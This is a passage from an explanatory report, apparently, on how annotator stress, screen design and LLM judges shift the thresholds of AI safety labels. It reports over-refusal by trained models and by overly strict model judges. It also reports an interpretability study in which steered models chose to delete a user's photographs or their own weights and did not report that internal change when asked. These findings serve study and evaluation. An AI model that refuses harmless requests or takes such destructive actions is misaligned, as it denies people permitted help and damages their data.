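| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| Human safety labels, corrected | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

Even after the correction, the model trained on human labels refused about 15% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for the helpfulness-only model and 3% for the rule-based one. It was also the safest of the three. The gap in refusals was smaller on 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, where the human-label model refused 4.5% and each of the others refused 0.5%.

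These results look much more like a change in threshold than in sensitivity. If every answer with forbidden content counts as a miss, the automatic scores give a d′ of 3.1 for the helpfulness-only model, 3.4 for the human-label model and 3.2 for the rule-based one. The corresponding values of c are 0.45, −0.67 and 0.05. Adding human labels therefore barely changed how well the model told harmful from harmless prompts, but it lowered the threshold by about 1.1, nearly four times the example annotator's drop from 1.0 to 0.7. The calculation is rough, since the safety score may also include answers to harmless prompts.

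The experiment shows that a few safety labels can strongly affect a model, but it is not evidence that stress caused the overrefusal, because nobody measured how stressed the annotators were. The first model failed because of a gap in the instructions, and the annotators may have rated every answer correctly. Mu and colleagues warn, however, that annotators without precise instructions may fall back on personal biases and make a model too cautious. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A majority vote would not correct this preference if most of the annotators shared it.

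Labels can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Mu and colleagues trained another model on outdated safety data, and it also refused many harmless prompts. If a team labeled too cautiously during one difficult month, its labels could affect new models for as long as the developer kept training on them.

The experiment is now dated in two respects. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. Other developers now include the kind of example that OpenAI's first dataset lacked. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers generated an unnecessary refusal for each safe prompt and labeled it the worse answer. A reward model trained this way depends less on whether annotators happen to see such refusals and rank them low.

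### Models trained on labels from different screens

The closest existing test of shared working conditions varied the layout of the annotators' screens. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a tweet-labeling task, whose data Beck and colleagues later analyzed for order effects. One version showed both labels on a single screen, and the other four asked about them separately, in different orders.

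People who saw both labels at once called 51.6% of the tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% in the other versions. They called 26.8% of the tweets hate speech, the lowest rate of any version, compared with a high of 33.5%. All versions used the same tweets and people were assigned to versions at random, so the design of the task probably caused the differences. One possible reason is that people who could select several labels settled for one.

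Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on each version's labels, using BERT, a small language model often used for classification. They repeated the training ten times to reduce the influence of chance and tested the models on 750 tweets left out of the training data. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels performed worst. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%.

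The agreement figures help separate random error from shared error. Kern and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For offensive language, the majority labels from the four separate-question versions agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.74, and the models trained on them agreed at 0.86 to 0.90. Training apparently removed much of the annotators' random error. The single-screen labels agreed with the others at only 0.63 to 0.66, and the model trained on them agreed with the other models at only 0.68 to 0.75. The gap remained after training, as one would expect if the single screen had shifted its annotators' labels in a common direction.

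For hate speech, training also increased agreement, but no version stood apart so clearly. The published results don't show whether the single-screen model flagged fewer tweets, as its annotators had. They show that a condition shared by a group of annotators can affect a model trained on their labels, but not that the model becomes stricter or more lenient by the same amount. The study varied the screens annotators saw rather than the annotators' state, although Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue affected the versions in which people went through all the tweets twice.

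Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) later confirmed, in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, that the labels are sensitive to the task design. They reanalyzed the human labels and had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Across the five human versions, the share of tweets called offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share called hate speech had one of 2.7. The language models' labels varied more, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six designs most comparable to the human ones. The researchers trained no classifiers on these labels and leave that test to future work, so the evidence that differences between screens affect a trained model still comes from one set of tweets and from models much smaller than today's assistants.

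## When the evaluator is a language model

Language models now produce many of the labels that human annotators once did, including scores on overrefusal tests and rewards in training, such as those from the rule-based grader in OpenAI's experiment. A model has no stress hormones and does not work shifts, so the research on stressed people does not apply to it directly. But its labels can change with the text it receives. A developer therefore needs to know whether a model judge is stricter than people, whether its threshold shifts with its instructions and the surrounding text, and whether anything like an emotional state affects it.

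Model judges sometimes flag harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones. Rewording their instructions can change their labels considerably. Distressing text has changed how models describe themselves, but its effect on their decisions is less clear.

### Strict and lenient judges

The best-known complaint about model judges is that they are too strict. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were safe, and three of the researchers then rechecked 152 of the answers. Of the 76 that GPT-4o had labeled unsafe, the three relabeled 5, 7 and 15 as safe, an average of 11.8% (the paper reports 11.33%). Of the 76 it had labeled safe, they relabeled 0, 1 and 3 as unsafe, an average of 1.8%.

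GPT-4o was clearly stricter than people in this sample, but the researchers had chosen equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, whereas GPT-4o called about 91% of their main model's answers safe. At the same relabeling rates, 1,000 such answers would include about 11 that GPT-4o wrongly flagged and 16 that it wrongly passed, which would make it slightly more lenient than people. The estimate of 16 is based on only four relabelings, so it is uncertain whether GPT-4o would be more lenient or stricter overall. The result also depends on which person sets the standard, since one researcher rejected three times as many "unsafe" verdicts as another.

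*SARSteer* (2025) gives clearer evidence of a strict judge. In a check of 500 answers, the judge flagged 43 that people considered safe and passed only three that they considered unsafe. It apparently flagged the safe answers because of their topic rather than their content, much as an annotator might react to the word "kill" in the question about a Python process.

A judge can also look lenient because of how researchers report its errors. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, and concludes that the judge is rarely too strict. But both figures are shares of all 270 answers checked, most of which were harmful. The published precision implies that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, so its threshold was close to neutral.

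Some judges are lenient. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models built to detect unsafe content on about 35,000 answers to disguised requests in Chinese. The models caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers. One of them, PolyGuard, did worse than random guessing, flagging 69% of the safe answers but only 43% of the unsafe ones.

Some of these misses have more to do with the benchmark's policy than with the judge. For example, one answer faithfully translates a French sentence praising smoking, and the benchmark counts it as unsafe because it adds no warning. YuFeng-XGuard, which caught the most unsafe answers overall, rated it safe, and many people might too.

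In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found both kinds of bias in small open models that labeled tweets. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral called 60% of non-hateful tweets hate speech. The table lists several judges from strictest to most lenient, with c calculated from the published counts or rates.

| Judge and material | Source | False alarms | Misses | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
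| Mistral, hate speech | Kotte | 60.4% | 5.1% | −0.95 |
| Judge of audio models' answers | *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% | −0.52 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, disguised requests | Yang and colleagues | 12.4% | 36.5% | 0.40 |
| Zephyr, offensive language | Kotte | 3.1% | 72.9% | 1.24 |
| WildGuard, disguised requests | Yang and colleagues | 3.1% | 76.9% | 1.30 |

The same model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. Mistral missed 31% of offensive tweets and falsely flagged 17% of inoffensive ones, so it leaned lenient on this task (c = 0.24).

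High agreement with people does not rule out such a bias. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked 80 samples and found that model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The judge in *SARSteer* agreed with people on 90.8% of answers, but 43 of its 46 disagreements went in the same direction.

### Instructions and surrounding text

Kotte also tested whether instructions change the labels models assign. He had Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen label hate speech, offensive language, opinions on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony under four different instructions. In the neutral instruction, he asked only for a label. In the safety-framed one, he told the model that it was "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and that it was being evaluated for alignment with human values. In the depersonalized one, he called it a deterministic text-classification function,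 and in the last, he asked it to reason briefly before answering.

The table shows the share of 500 tweets that each model called hate speech. The correct share was 43.0%.

| Instruction | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Safety-framed | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Depersonalized | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Step-by-step | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

All three models used the harmful label less under safety framing, by 2.6, 5.2 and 2.0 percentage points. By contrast, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts stressing refusal made models refuse more readily. Perhaps a model told to be fair and avoid harm becomes reluctant to accuse a tweet's author of hatred, but this is conjecture. The depersonalized instruction, which didn't mention safety, lowered use of the label even more in every model, so the safety language may not have caused the drop. Qwen's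 change amounts to only 10 tweets.

On abortion, the instructions had no consistent effect. The correct share of tweets opposing abortion was 67.5%. Safety framing lowered Mistral's estimate from 43.9% to 37.1% and Zephyr's from 27.9% to 25.0%, but raised Qwen's from 43.9% to 46.1%.

The shares alone can hide large errors. Zephyr's neutral estimate for hate speech was exactly right only because its errors canceled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and falsely flagged 23.9% of the others. Step-by-step reasoning made its overall estimate less accurate but its labels for individual tweets more accurate. Misses fell to 20.2%, and the published figures imply that false alarms also fell slightly, to about 22%. A developer who looked only at the overall share would have mistaken this gain in sensitivity for a new bias.

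These are small models, but larger ones also respond to wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the instructions. If apparent danger is normally distributed across the answers, Claude's threshold for calling an answer harmful moved by about 0.8 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the threshold of Beck and colleagues' annotators moved by about 0.1 standard deviations over 50 tweets.

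Most of this variation came from rewordings that were meant to be equivalent. For example, the strictest versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while others called it a senior AI safety evaluator. The wording mattered most for copyright, where the share judged harmful varied by up to 39.6 points. That share varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological threats and not at all for harassment. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which wording was most accurate.

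Other text shown to the judge may also affect its verdicts. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of answers, one given without stored memories and one with them. When judging answers given without memories, the model falsely flagged 4.5% of the safe ones and missed 4.8% of the unsafe ones. When judging answers given with memories, it also saw the retrieved material, and it falsely flagged 16.5% and missed 1.1%. Its criterion (c) fell from 0.01 to −0.65, while its sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.3. The judge may have reacted to the retrieved text, but the answers also differed, so the comparison cannot prove that it did.

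*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that adding completely irrelevant information barely changed most judges' overall performance. But that measure combines false positives and false negatives, so a rise in one could have offset a fall in the other.

A long document may be a language model's nearest equivalent to a tiring shift. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models became worse at identifying harmful sentences in longer, mixed text. Unlike an annotator, a model starts afresh with each request if the developer submits it in a new conversation. But earlier requests could affect the labels of later ones if the developer puts hundreds into one prompt to save money.

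### Distressing text and "anxious" answers

Some researchers have tried to induce anxiety in models as psychologists do in people. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire and kept the six that answered consistently. They then placed a short text before each question, which either described something that made the writer anxious or stated a neutral fact, such as how the chocolate chip cookie was invented. All six models gave more anxious answers after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

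The researchers next tested for social bias. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story does not include this information, so naming either person counts as biased. Anxious and neutral introductory texts increased biased answers by about the same amount compared with no introductory text. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were associated with somewhat more bias, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1. GPT-4's training data included the test, so it may have learned the answers.

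The experiment is weak evidence that anxiety in particular affects a model's judgments, since a story about cookies had much the same effect. If the small additional effect is real, it might carry over to harmlessness labels, although the experiment tested a different task. A model that guesses who cannot use a phone might also guess that an ambiguous request is malicious, which would produce false alarms.

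*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) found that accounts of traumatic events raised GPT-4's anxiety score. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level. The University of Zurich noted that the effect of such changes on a model's performance was not yet known. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) suggests that the effect is usually small, since emotional text placed before a task rarely changed accuracy much, and stronger wording caused only a mild decline on medical questions.

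Emotion in the request itself may have more influence. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), users described a premature decision to six commercial models, giving the same facts either neutrally or with signs of distress. The average endorsement score rose from 27.9 to 41.8 when the user was distressed, though Claude Opus showed no significant change. If distress affected a judge similarly, the judge might pass a risky request because the person asking sounded desperate. However, the models were advising users, not labeling requests as harmful.

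### Injected pain, sadness and fear

A more direct method changes a model's internal activity without changing its instructions. Researchers compare the activity produced by sentences about pain with the activity produced by similar sentences about other things. The difference is a "direction", a pattern of numbers that they can add to the model's activity as it runs. In earlier research by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, adding a pain direction made specially trained models far more likely to choose a button that would delete a user's photographs or the model's own weights, but adding a fear direction of the same strength did not.

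*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can report such a state. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16 to 29% with the sadness direction. Yet in 2,880 other trials with the pain direction, it never named pain when asked what had changed. Even when the direction stayed active during the question, at about the strength used in the earlier research, no model version in the study named pain in more than 1.9% of reports.

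A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity still distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After a little training, the models also reported the correct state every time on new tasks. Their earlier failure to name pain therefore did not mean that the direction had faded by the time they answered. At the highest strength, a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, named pain in 38% of its reports, compared with at most 3.9% for the Qwen models. But Llama named pain just as often when judging a neutral passage by someone else, so these answers are poor evidence that it was describing its own state.

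Researchers disagree about what the pain direction represents. One group argues that it only marks pain as a topic, regardless of who is suffering. Ferrara found that first-person and third-person descriptions of pain shared most of the pattern, but that first-person descriptions activated it about twice as strongly. In some layers of the network, insults aimed at the model activated it more than the same insults aimed at someone else, and in other layers they activated it less.

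None of this shows that a model feels anxiety or pain. A model that has just read an anxious text may give anxious answers because they fit the text. The injected direction comes from sentences about pain, and its effect on choices shows only that it influences behavior. The models' failure to report the direction is not evidence that they feel nothing, because a system can fail to describe a state that affects it. A model trained to name the direction may only have learned to classify its own activity.

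The lesson for labeling is that a model's own account is a poor test of whether something has changed its judgment. Deleting photographs is very different from labeling a request, and Ferrara did not test whether the directions shift harmlessness labels. But if a direction did shift them, asking the judge how it felt would probably not reveal it.

### The same shift in every label

A biased model judge can affect training data more than a stressed annotator can, because it may produce all the labels. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels raises overall support for refusal on the painkiller question from 30% to 33%. If new instructions gave a model judge the same bias and it produced every label, support would rise to 45%.

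A majority vote among independent annotators reduces errors, but asking the same model repeatedly does little to reduce them. A model set to choose its most likely answer would normally give the same verdict every time, so a vote would leave its error rate unchanged.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test, some requests hid a harmful phrase in the first characters of successive lines. When models wrote such text, none of the seven judges caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers. Kotte's three models all underestimated opposition to abortion under all four instructions, so the average of their estimates would also have been too low.

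Shared mistakes can also make the audit less accurate. Yang and colleagues took their reference labels mainly from three other language models, and people checked only 20% of the labels on which all three agreed. If all three made the same mistake, it would usually become the reference label, and a judge that answered correctly would lose points.

A model judge does have one advantage over a stressed annotator, who can't be returned to an earlier state of mind. If a change in the instructions made the judge too strict, the developer can restore the old instructions and relabel everything, provided someone recorded which model and instructions produced each label.

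## Controls in labeling design

A developer who relies on human annotators needs to detect shifts in the annotators' labels or arrange the work to make shifts less likely. Items with known labels can reveal a shift across a team, but a single session contains too few of them to show whether one annotator's labels have shifted. Breaks, random order and fair audits are sensible precautions, though the evidence for them reveals little about annotators' thresholds. An experiment with fewer than 70 annotators could show whether acute stress lowers the threshold for calling a request harmful by as much as 0.3.

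### Seeding sessions with known items

A developer can mix items with known labels, often called seeds, into every session without marking them. Half should be harmless requests that sound alarming, like the question about killing a Python process, because they make a change in an annotator's threshold easier to detect than bland requests do. If the example annotator's threshold drops from 1.0 to 0.7, her false alarm rate rises from 30.9% to 42.1% on alarming harmless requests with an average apparent danger of 0.5, but only from 2.3% to 4.5% on bland requests with an average of −1. The other half should be harmful and, for the same reason, should include requests that sound mild.

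Existing datasets are a risky source of seeds. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* judged difficult prompts from an older dataset without seeing the original labels, and reversed 27.5% of those labels. A seed is useful only if several experts on the policy agree on its label and can point to the rule that settles it. Developers need to replace seeds regularly because annotators may start to recognize them.

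A mixed-effects probit model can then estimate sensitivity and threshold for each annotator and session. Let h be +½ for a harmful seed and −½ for a harmless one. When annotator i judges seed j in session s,

P("harmful") = Φ(d′ᵢₛ · h − cᵢₛ + vⱼ)

where v is how alarming the seed is compared with others of its kind. For a typical seed, v is zero and the formula gives a hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − c) and a false alarm rate of Φ(−d′/2 − c), which match the earlier definitions of d′ and c. A second equation relates the threshold to working conditions:

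cᵢₛ = annotator's usual c + β₁ · time on task + β₂ · recent exposure + β₃ · state rating + other variation between sessions

The model uses an equation of the same form for sensitivity. It estimates one set of β values for the whole team, while allowing annotators, sessions and seeds to differ. A negative β₃ would mean that annotators label more strictly when they report more stress.

The state rating could be a single optional question, such as how tense the annotator feels from 0 to 10. She should answer it before the session, because a later answer could reflect what she had just read. The analysis should compare each rating with her own average. Otherwise, a lasting difference between anxious and calm people could look like an effect of temporary stress. Recent exposure could be measured as the number of graphic items she saw in the past hour. If items arrive in random order, exposure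 varies by chance, so β₂ can show a causal effect, while β₃ shows only an association because nobody assigns stress at random.

A single session gives only a rough estimate of an annotator's threshold. With 20 harmless and 20 harmful seeds of the difficulty described above, the standard error of c is about 0.21, so an annotator would appear at least 0.3 stricter than usual in about 7% of sessions by chance alone. To detect a real shift of 0.3 reliably, an auditor would need about eight calm and eight stressful sessions from the same annotator, and more if her threshold also drifts for other reasons. The mixed model accounts for this uncertainty by pulling extreme estimates toward her usual threshold. If true thresholds vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the model shrinks an apparent drop of 0.3 to about 0.1.

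A team's average threshold can be estimated much more precisely than one annotator's. If 50 annotators each complete one session, the sampling error in their average is only about 0.03. Majority voting cannot remove a shift shared by the whole team, so this is also the most useful kind of shift to monitor. The developer should draw seeds at random each week, because otherwise an unusually alarming batch could look like a change in the team.

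### Other reasons for disagreement

An annotator may disagree with a seed's label for reasons unrelated to her state. She may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the policy may be unclear, or she may hold different values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three reasons and infer each annotator's unwritten policy from her labels, without asking her to explain them.

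Their method lists which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, each text mentions. It then fits a simple model that predicts "unsafe" when certain concepts or combinations of concepts appear. To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. For five language models acting as annotators, the fitted models predicted 71% to 83% of their labels on new texts.

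Oesterling and colleagues also applied the method to 123 people who each judged the same 350 conversations. Some marked safe answers unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge only the answer. Others objected to answers that changed the subject without refusing, a case the policy did not settle. Judgments also differed by generation. When a user argued that the Earth was flat and the model replied kindly and then changed the subject, Millennials tended to call the answer unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

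Temporary states are not among the three categories, but a developer could fit separate models to an annotator's calm and stressful sessions. If fear of fraud had made her stricter only about money, the concepts related to fraud should gain weight. A general shift would be harder to find, because lowering the example annotator's threshold from 1.0 to 0.7 changes only about 8% of her labels, while the fitted models failed to predict at least 17%. The method's concepts can also count only toward harm, so it could not easily show that a tired annotator had forgotten an exception for fiction, since the exception makes a text more acceptable.

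Rating scales provide another check. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose two measures of how well raters respond to severity. One asks whether items with higher ratings are more likely to be harmful according to a reference label. The other is roughly the chance that a harmful item gets a higher rating than a harmless one:

Σ P(rating below s | harmless) × P(rating of s | harmful), summed over all ratings s

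Both measures depend mainly on the order of the ratings. If an annotator began rating everything one point more harmful, the measures would barely change until her ratings reached the top of the scale. A drop in the measures would suggest lower sensitivity, while a higher average rating without a drop would suggest a shifted threshold. Mishra and colleagues used the measures to compare demographic groups, and nobody has yet shown that they can track one person from day to day.

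Lasting differences between groups of raters can be nearly as large as the shift an auditor is looking for. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images. Women were more likely than men to give the higher rating (a probability of 0.55), and Black raters were more likely than white raters to do so (0.57). If ratings are normally distributed, these probabilities correspond to differences of about 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations. When raters were asked how harmful *others* would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. A stressed team and a calm team with different members could therefore give different ratings for reasons unrelated to stress.

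The pattern of errors over time helps separate these explanations:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator becomes stricter or more lenient for some sessions, then returns to her usual threshold | Temporary state | Adjust her schedule and have others relabel close cases |
| An annotator repeatedly judges the request when the task is to judge the answer | Misunderstood instructions | Retrain her |
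| An annotator mislabels obvious seeds in both directions | Careless slips | Check her pace and the screen design |
| Annotators disagree about the same kind of item even in calm sessions | Unclear policy | Rewrite the rule |
| Groups differ steadily on the same kind of item | Different values | Decide explicitly which view the policy adopts |

These explanations can overlap, because an unclear rule leaves more to an annotator's judgment and so may give stress more influence over her labels.

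### Order, rest and time

Showing items in random order takes almost no effort and keeps any order effects from always falling on the same items, though annotators still tire. Rastogi and colleagues shuffled the images in their dataset and gave each annotator about 50. In *Paved with True Intents*, each annotator received prompts from a different band of predicted harm, in the order of the original dataset. If one of these annotators labeled more prompts harmful than another did, the difference could come from her prompts, her usual threshold, her state that day or a combination of these. One possible drawback of random order is that annotators must switch between rules more often, which is harder under acute stress.

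Even short sessions can worsen mood. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people in South Korea moderated 100 news comments, half of them hateful. In the control group, the task took 18 minutes on average, and the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings fell from 12.0 to 2.0 on a scale from −24 to 24. The drop is a reason to limit exposure, but it doesn't show that the annotators' thresholds changed.

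The evidence on how to spend breaks is mixed. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which videos of landscapes and baby animals improved the mood of people annotating car accidents, and another in which cute images did not help people moderating abusive text. Breaks reduce output, and shorter shifts require more annotators, each of whom needs training. A developer that already uses seeds could look for when in a shift errors begin to rise and schedule breaks before then.

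Letting annotators skip distressing items protects them but can bias the labels. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* could mark a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous or they did not want to label it. The researchers removed 11.4% of annotations, mostly because annotators had marked the prompts for removal. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to view or skip it and offered an "unsure" answer.

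Suppose half of annotators would call an item harmful. If 20% of that half skip it because it upsets them, while only 5% of the others do, the share of "harmful" labels falls from 50% to 46%. The developer should therefore record skips, send skipped items to other annotators and check whether the people who skip usually label more strictly. Annotators should not lose pay for skipping, or those who most need the option may not use it.

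Giving annotators more time per prompt is a more expensive control. The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about what the user wanted. At that pace, an eight-hour day without breaks would produce about 500 labels, a third of the usual workload of the moderators in India. Writing down the user's goal may also protect against a hasty reaction to one word. An annotator who writes "wants to stop a computer program" is unlikely to label the Python question harmful.

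Training on the sentences did improve a classifier. Its average score on new data rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the new human labels, and to 0.822 when the training data also included the sentences. This result doesn't show that writing the sentences made the annotators' labels more accurate or less sensitive to stress.

A cheaper measure is to make both labels equally easy to give, for example by requiring a short reason for both or for neither. Hurried annotators would then save no time by favoring one label. Paying annotators by the hour would also weaken their incentive to rush, but slow work would then cost the developer more.

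### Audits that count both errors

An audit that penalizes both errors equally can still favor the harmless label if most of the audited requests are harmless. Seeds don't have this problem because half of them are harmful. For example, if harmless seeds have an average apparent danger of 0.5 and harmful ones 1.5, an annotator facing equal penalties scores best by labeling requests harmful above a threshold of 1.0, halfway between the averages.

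The harmful seeds must include mild-sounding requests for this to work. If only the harmless seeds are unusual and the harmful ones keep their ordinary average of 2, the best threshold rises to 1.25. Annotators who learned to do well on such an audit would become too permissive in the rest of their work.

Equal penalties are also wrong if the policy calls for a different threshold. Treating misses as 20 times as bad as false alarms gave a best threshold of about 0.6 when 10% of requests were harmful. To encourage that threshold, this audit should penalize a miss about 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio is much smaller than 20 because the seeds contain a far higher share of harmful items and are harder to tell apart.

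Feedback should give annotators their actual rates of both misses and false alarms, since exaggerated figures for misses made Kunar and colleagues' volunteers stricter. A warning about one missed request could have a similar effect if it includes no information about false alarms. The main drawbacks of a better audit are the expert time it requires and the labels lost to seeds. In a session of 400 items, 40 seeds take up 10% of the work.

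### Specific rules and recorded attributes

Specific rules reduce the influence of an annotator's state of mind, because the annotator can look for something definite instead of estimating a risk. But each new exception is another thing a stressed annotator may forget. The policy should therefore appear beside the item being labeled, perhaps with only the relevant rules showing.

A developer can go further and replace the overall verdict with several factual questions. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tried this with a language model as the evaluator. The model recorded six attributes of each request, including its topic, whether it concerned fiction and whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. It also recorded four attributes of each answer, such as whether it was a refusal. Eight fixed rules converted these attributes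 into one of five verdicts, ranked here from best to worst:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The answer with the better verdict became the preferred one. If that was a refusal, an auditor could see which attributes had led to the label and recompute it without running the model again.

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B on 465 labeled pairs and repeated the training five times. The model refused 45.19% of a difficult set of harmless OR-Bench prompts before training and 40.82% on average afterward. Refusals of toxic prompts fell from 86.11% to 84.98%. In signal detection terms, c and d′ rose only slightly, by about 0.08 and 0.06. Most of the pairs ranked a helpful answer above an unjustified refusal, which may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's first dataset often lacked such examples.

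A control model helps isolate the effect of recording a request's attributes once and using them for both answers in a pair. The control was trained on the same pairs, labeled with the same rules, but the evaluator read the request again with each answer. In 291 of 481 pairs, the evaluator then described the same request differently for the two answers. The model trained with shared attributes refused harmless prompts less often than the control, by 2.99 percentage points, with no detectable difference in refusals of toxic prompts.

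The method makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them. Six people labeled 200 requests for comparison with the model's labels. The model reported a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times when there was none, and never missed a real one. Under the rules, such a false report can make a refusal of a harmless request look justified. The model also failed to provide usable attributes for eight requests, all among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. A developer that dropped failed items would lose data on self-harm, where mistakes could be most serious.

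Human annotators could record similar attributes, although Lyu and Rahmani did not test this. An anxious annotator might still see instructions where there are none, but an auditor could then tell which answer had changed. A developer that later revised its policy could also recompute many labels without showing anyone the distressing text again. The extra questions would take time, and an annotator might choose answers to fit a verdict she had already reached.

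### Blurring images and softening text

Some developers try to protect annotators by changing what they see. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked online workers to sort images into categories such as graphic or safe. Some workers saw clear images, some saw permanently blurred ones, and others could remove the blur by moving a slider, clicking on parts of the image or hovering over them.

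Permanent blur reduced accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at medium strength and 26.9 points at high strength. None of the adjustable versions differed significantly from clear images in accuracy or speed. Workers who revealed the image with the mouse reported less emotional exhaustion than those who saw clear images, and fewer expected such work to drain them emotionally (18% versus 40%). But removing the blur by clicking seemed to make the work more tiring, and no version measurably reduced negative mood.

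Each worker saw only nine images, so the experiment provides little evidence about full shifts. It also measured only overall accuracy, which can hide a change in threshold.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, one group of 20 saw the original comments. For a second group, the software hid the person or group under attack, and for a third it replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. A fourth group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words. Because half of the comments were hateful, the error rates and thresholds in this table follow from the published accuracy and detection rates.

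| Version | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Misses | False alarms | Threshold c | Minutes per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 38% | 4% | 0.7 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 46% | 4% | 0.8 | 18.1 |
| Offensive phrases softened | 3.66 | 33% | 7% | 0.5 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals available | 3.58 | 29% | 13% | 0.3 | 25.2 |

Accuracy was 79% both for people who saw the original comments and for people who saw softened versions but could reveal the originals. The second group apparently missed fewer hateful comments and deleted more harmless ones. They may have become stricter because they knew the software had softened the text, or because the extra steps made them more careful. The differences in accuracy and detection were not statistically significant, and the nine-point gap in misses is about as large as its standard error.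 The experiment therefore doesn't show that their threshold for deleting comments changed, though equal accuracy doesn't rule that out.

Softening phrases made comments seem less hateful but didn't improve annotators' mood or reduce their fatigue. Even so, 75% of the people who saw softened phrases agreed that the softening had protected their well-being, so annotators' opinions of a protective tool may differ from its measured effect. The softening also made the work take about 40% longer.

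In two trials published in 2026, which used the simulated moderation task mentioned earlier, neither blurring images nor removing their color reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusive memories. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to clear, blurred or gray images. In the other, 365 people chose a format, and 70% preferred clear images, often because they wanted to judge accurately. Both trials used a fixed blur, so they do not contradict Das and colleagues' more promising results with adjustable blur.

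In the randomized trial, people flagged about 13.5 of 14 clear violations in every format. This is weak evidence that the format left their judgments unchanged, because the violations were obvious. The researchers had also excluded 40 people who misjudged any of eight harmless images. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it also removed the false alarms that would reveal a lower threshold for flagging.

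Protecting workers and stabilizing labels are separate aims. A break that spares an annotator distress is worthwhile even if her labels do not change, and a tool that makes labels more stable could still leave her exhausted. Trials should measure both outcomes and report misses and false alarms separately.

### Privacy and the danger of screening

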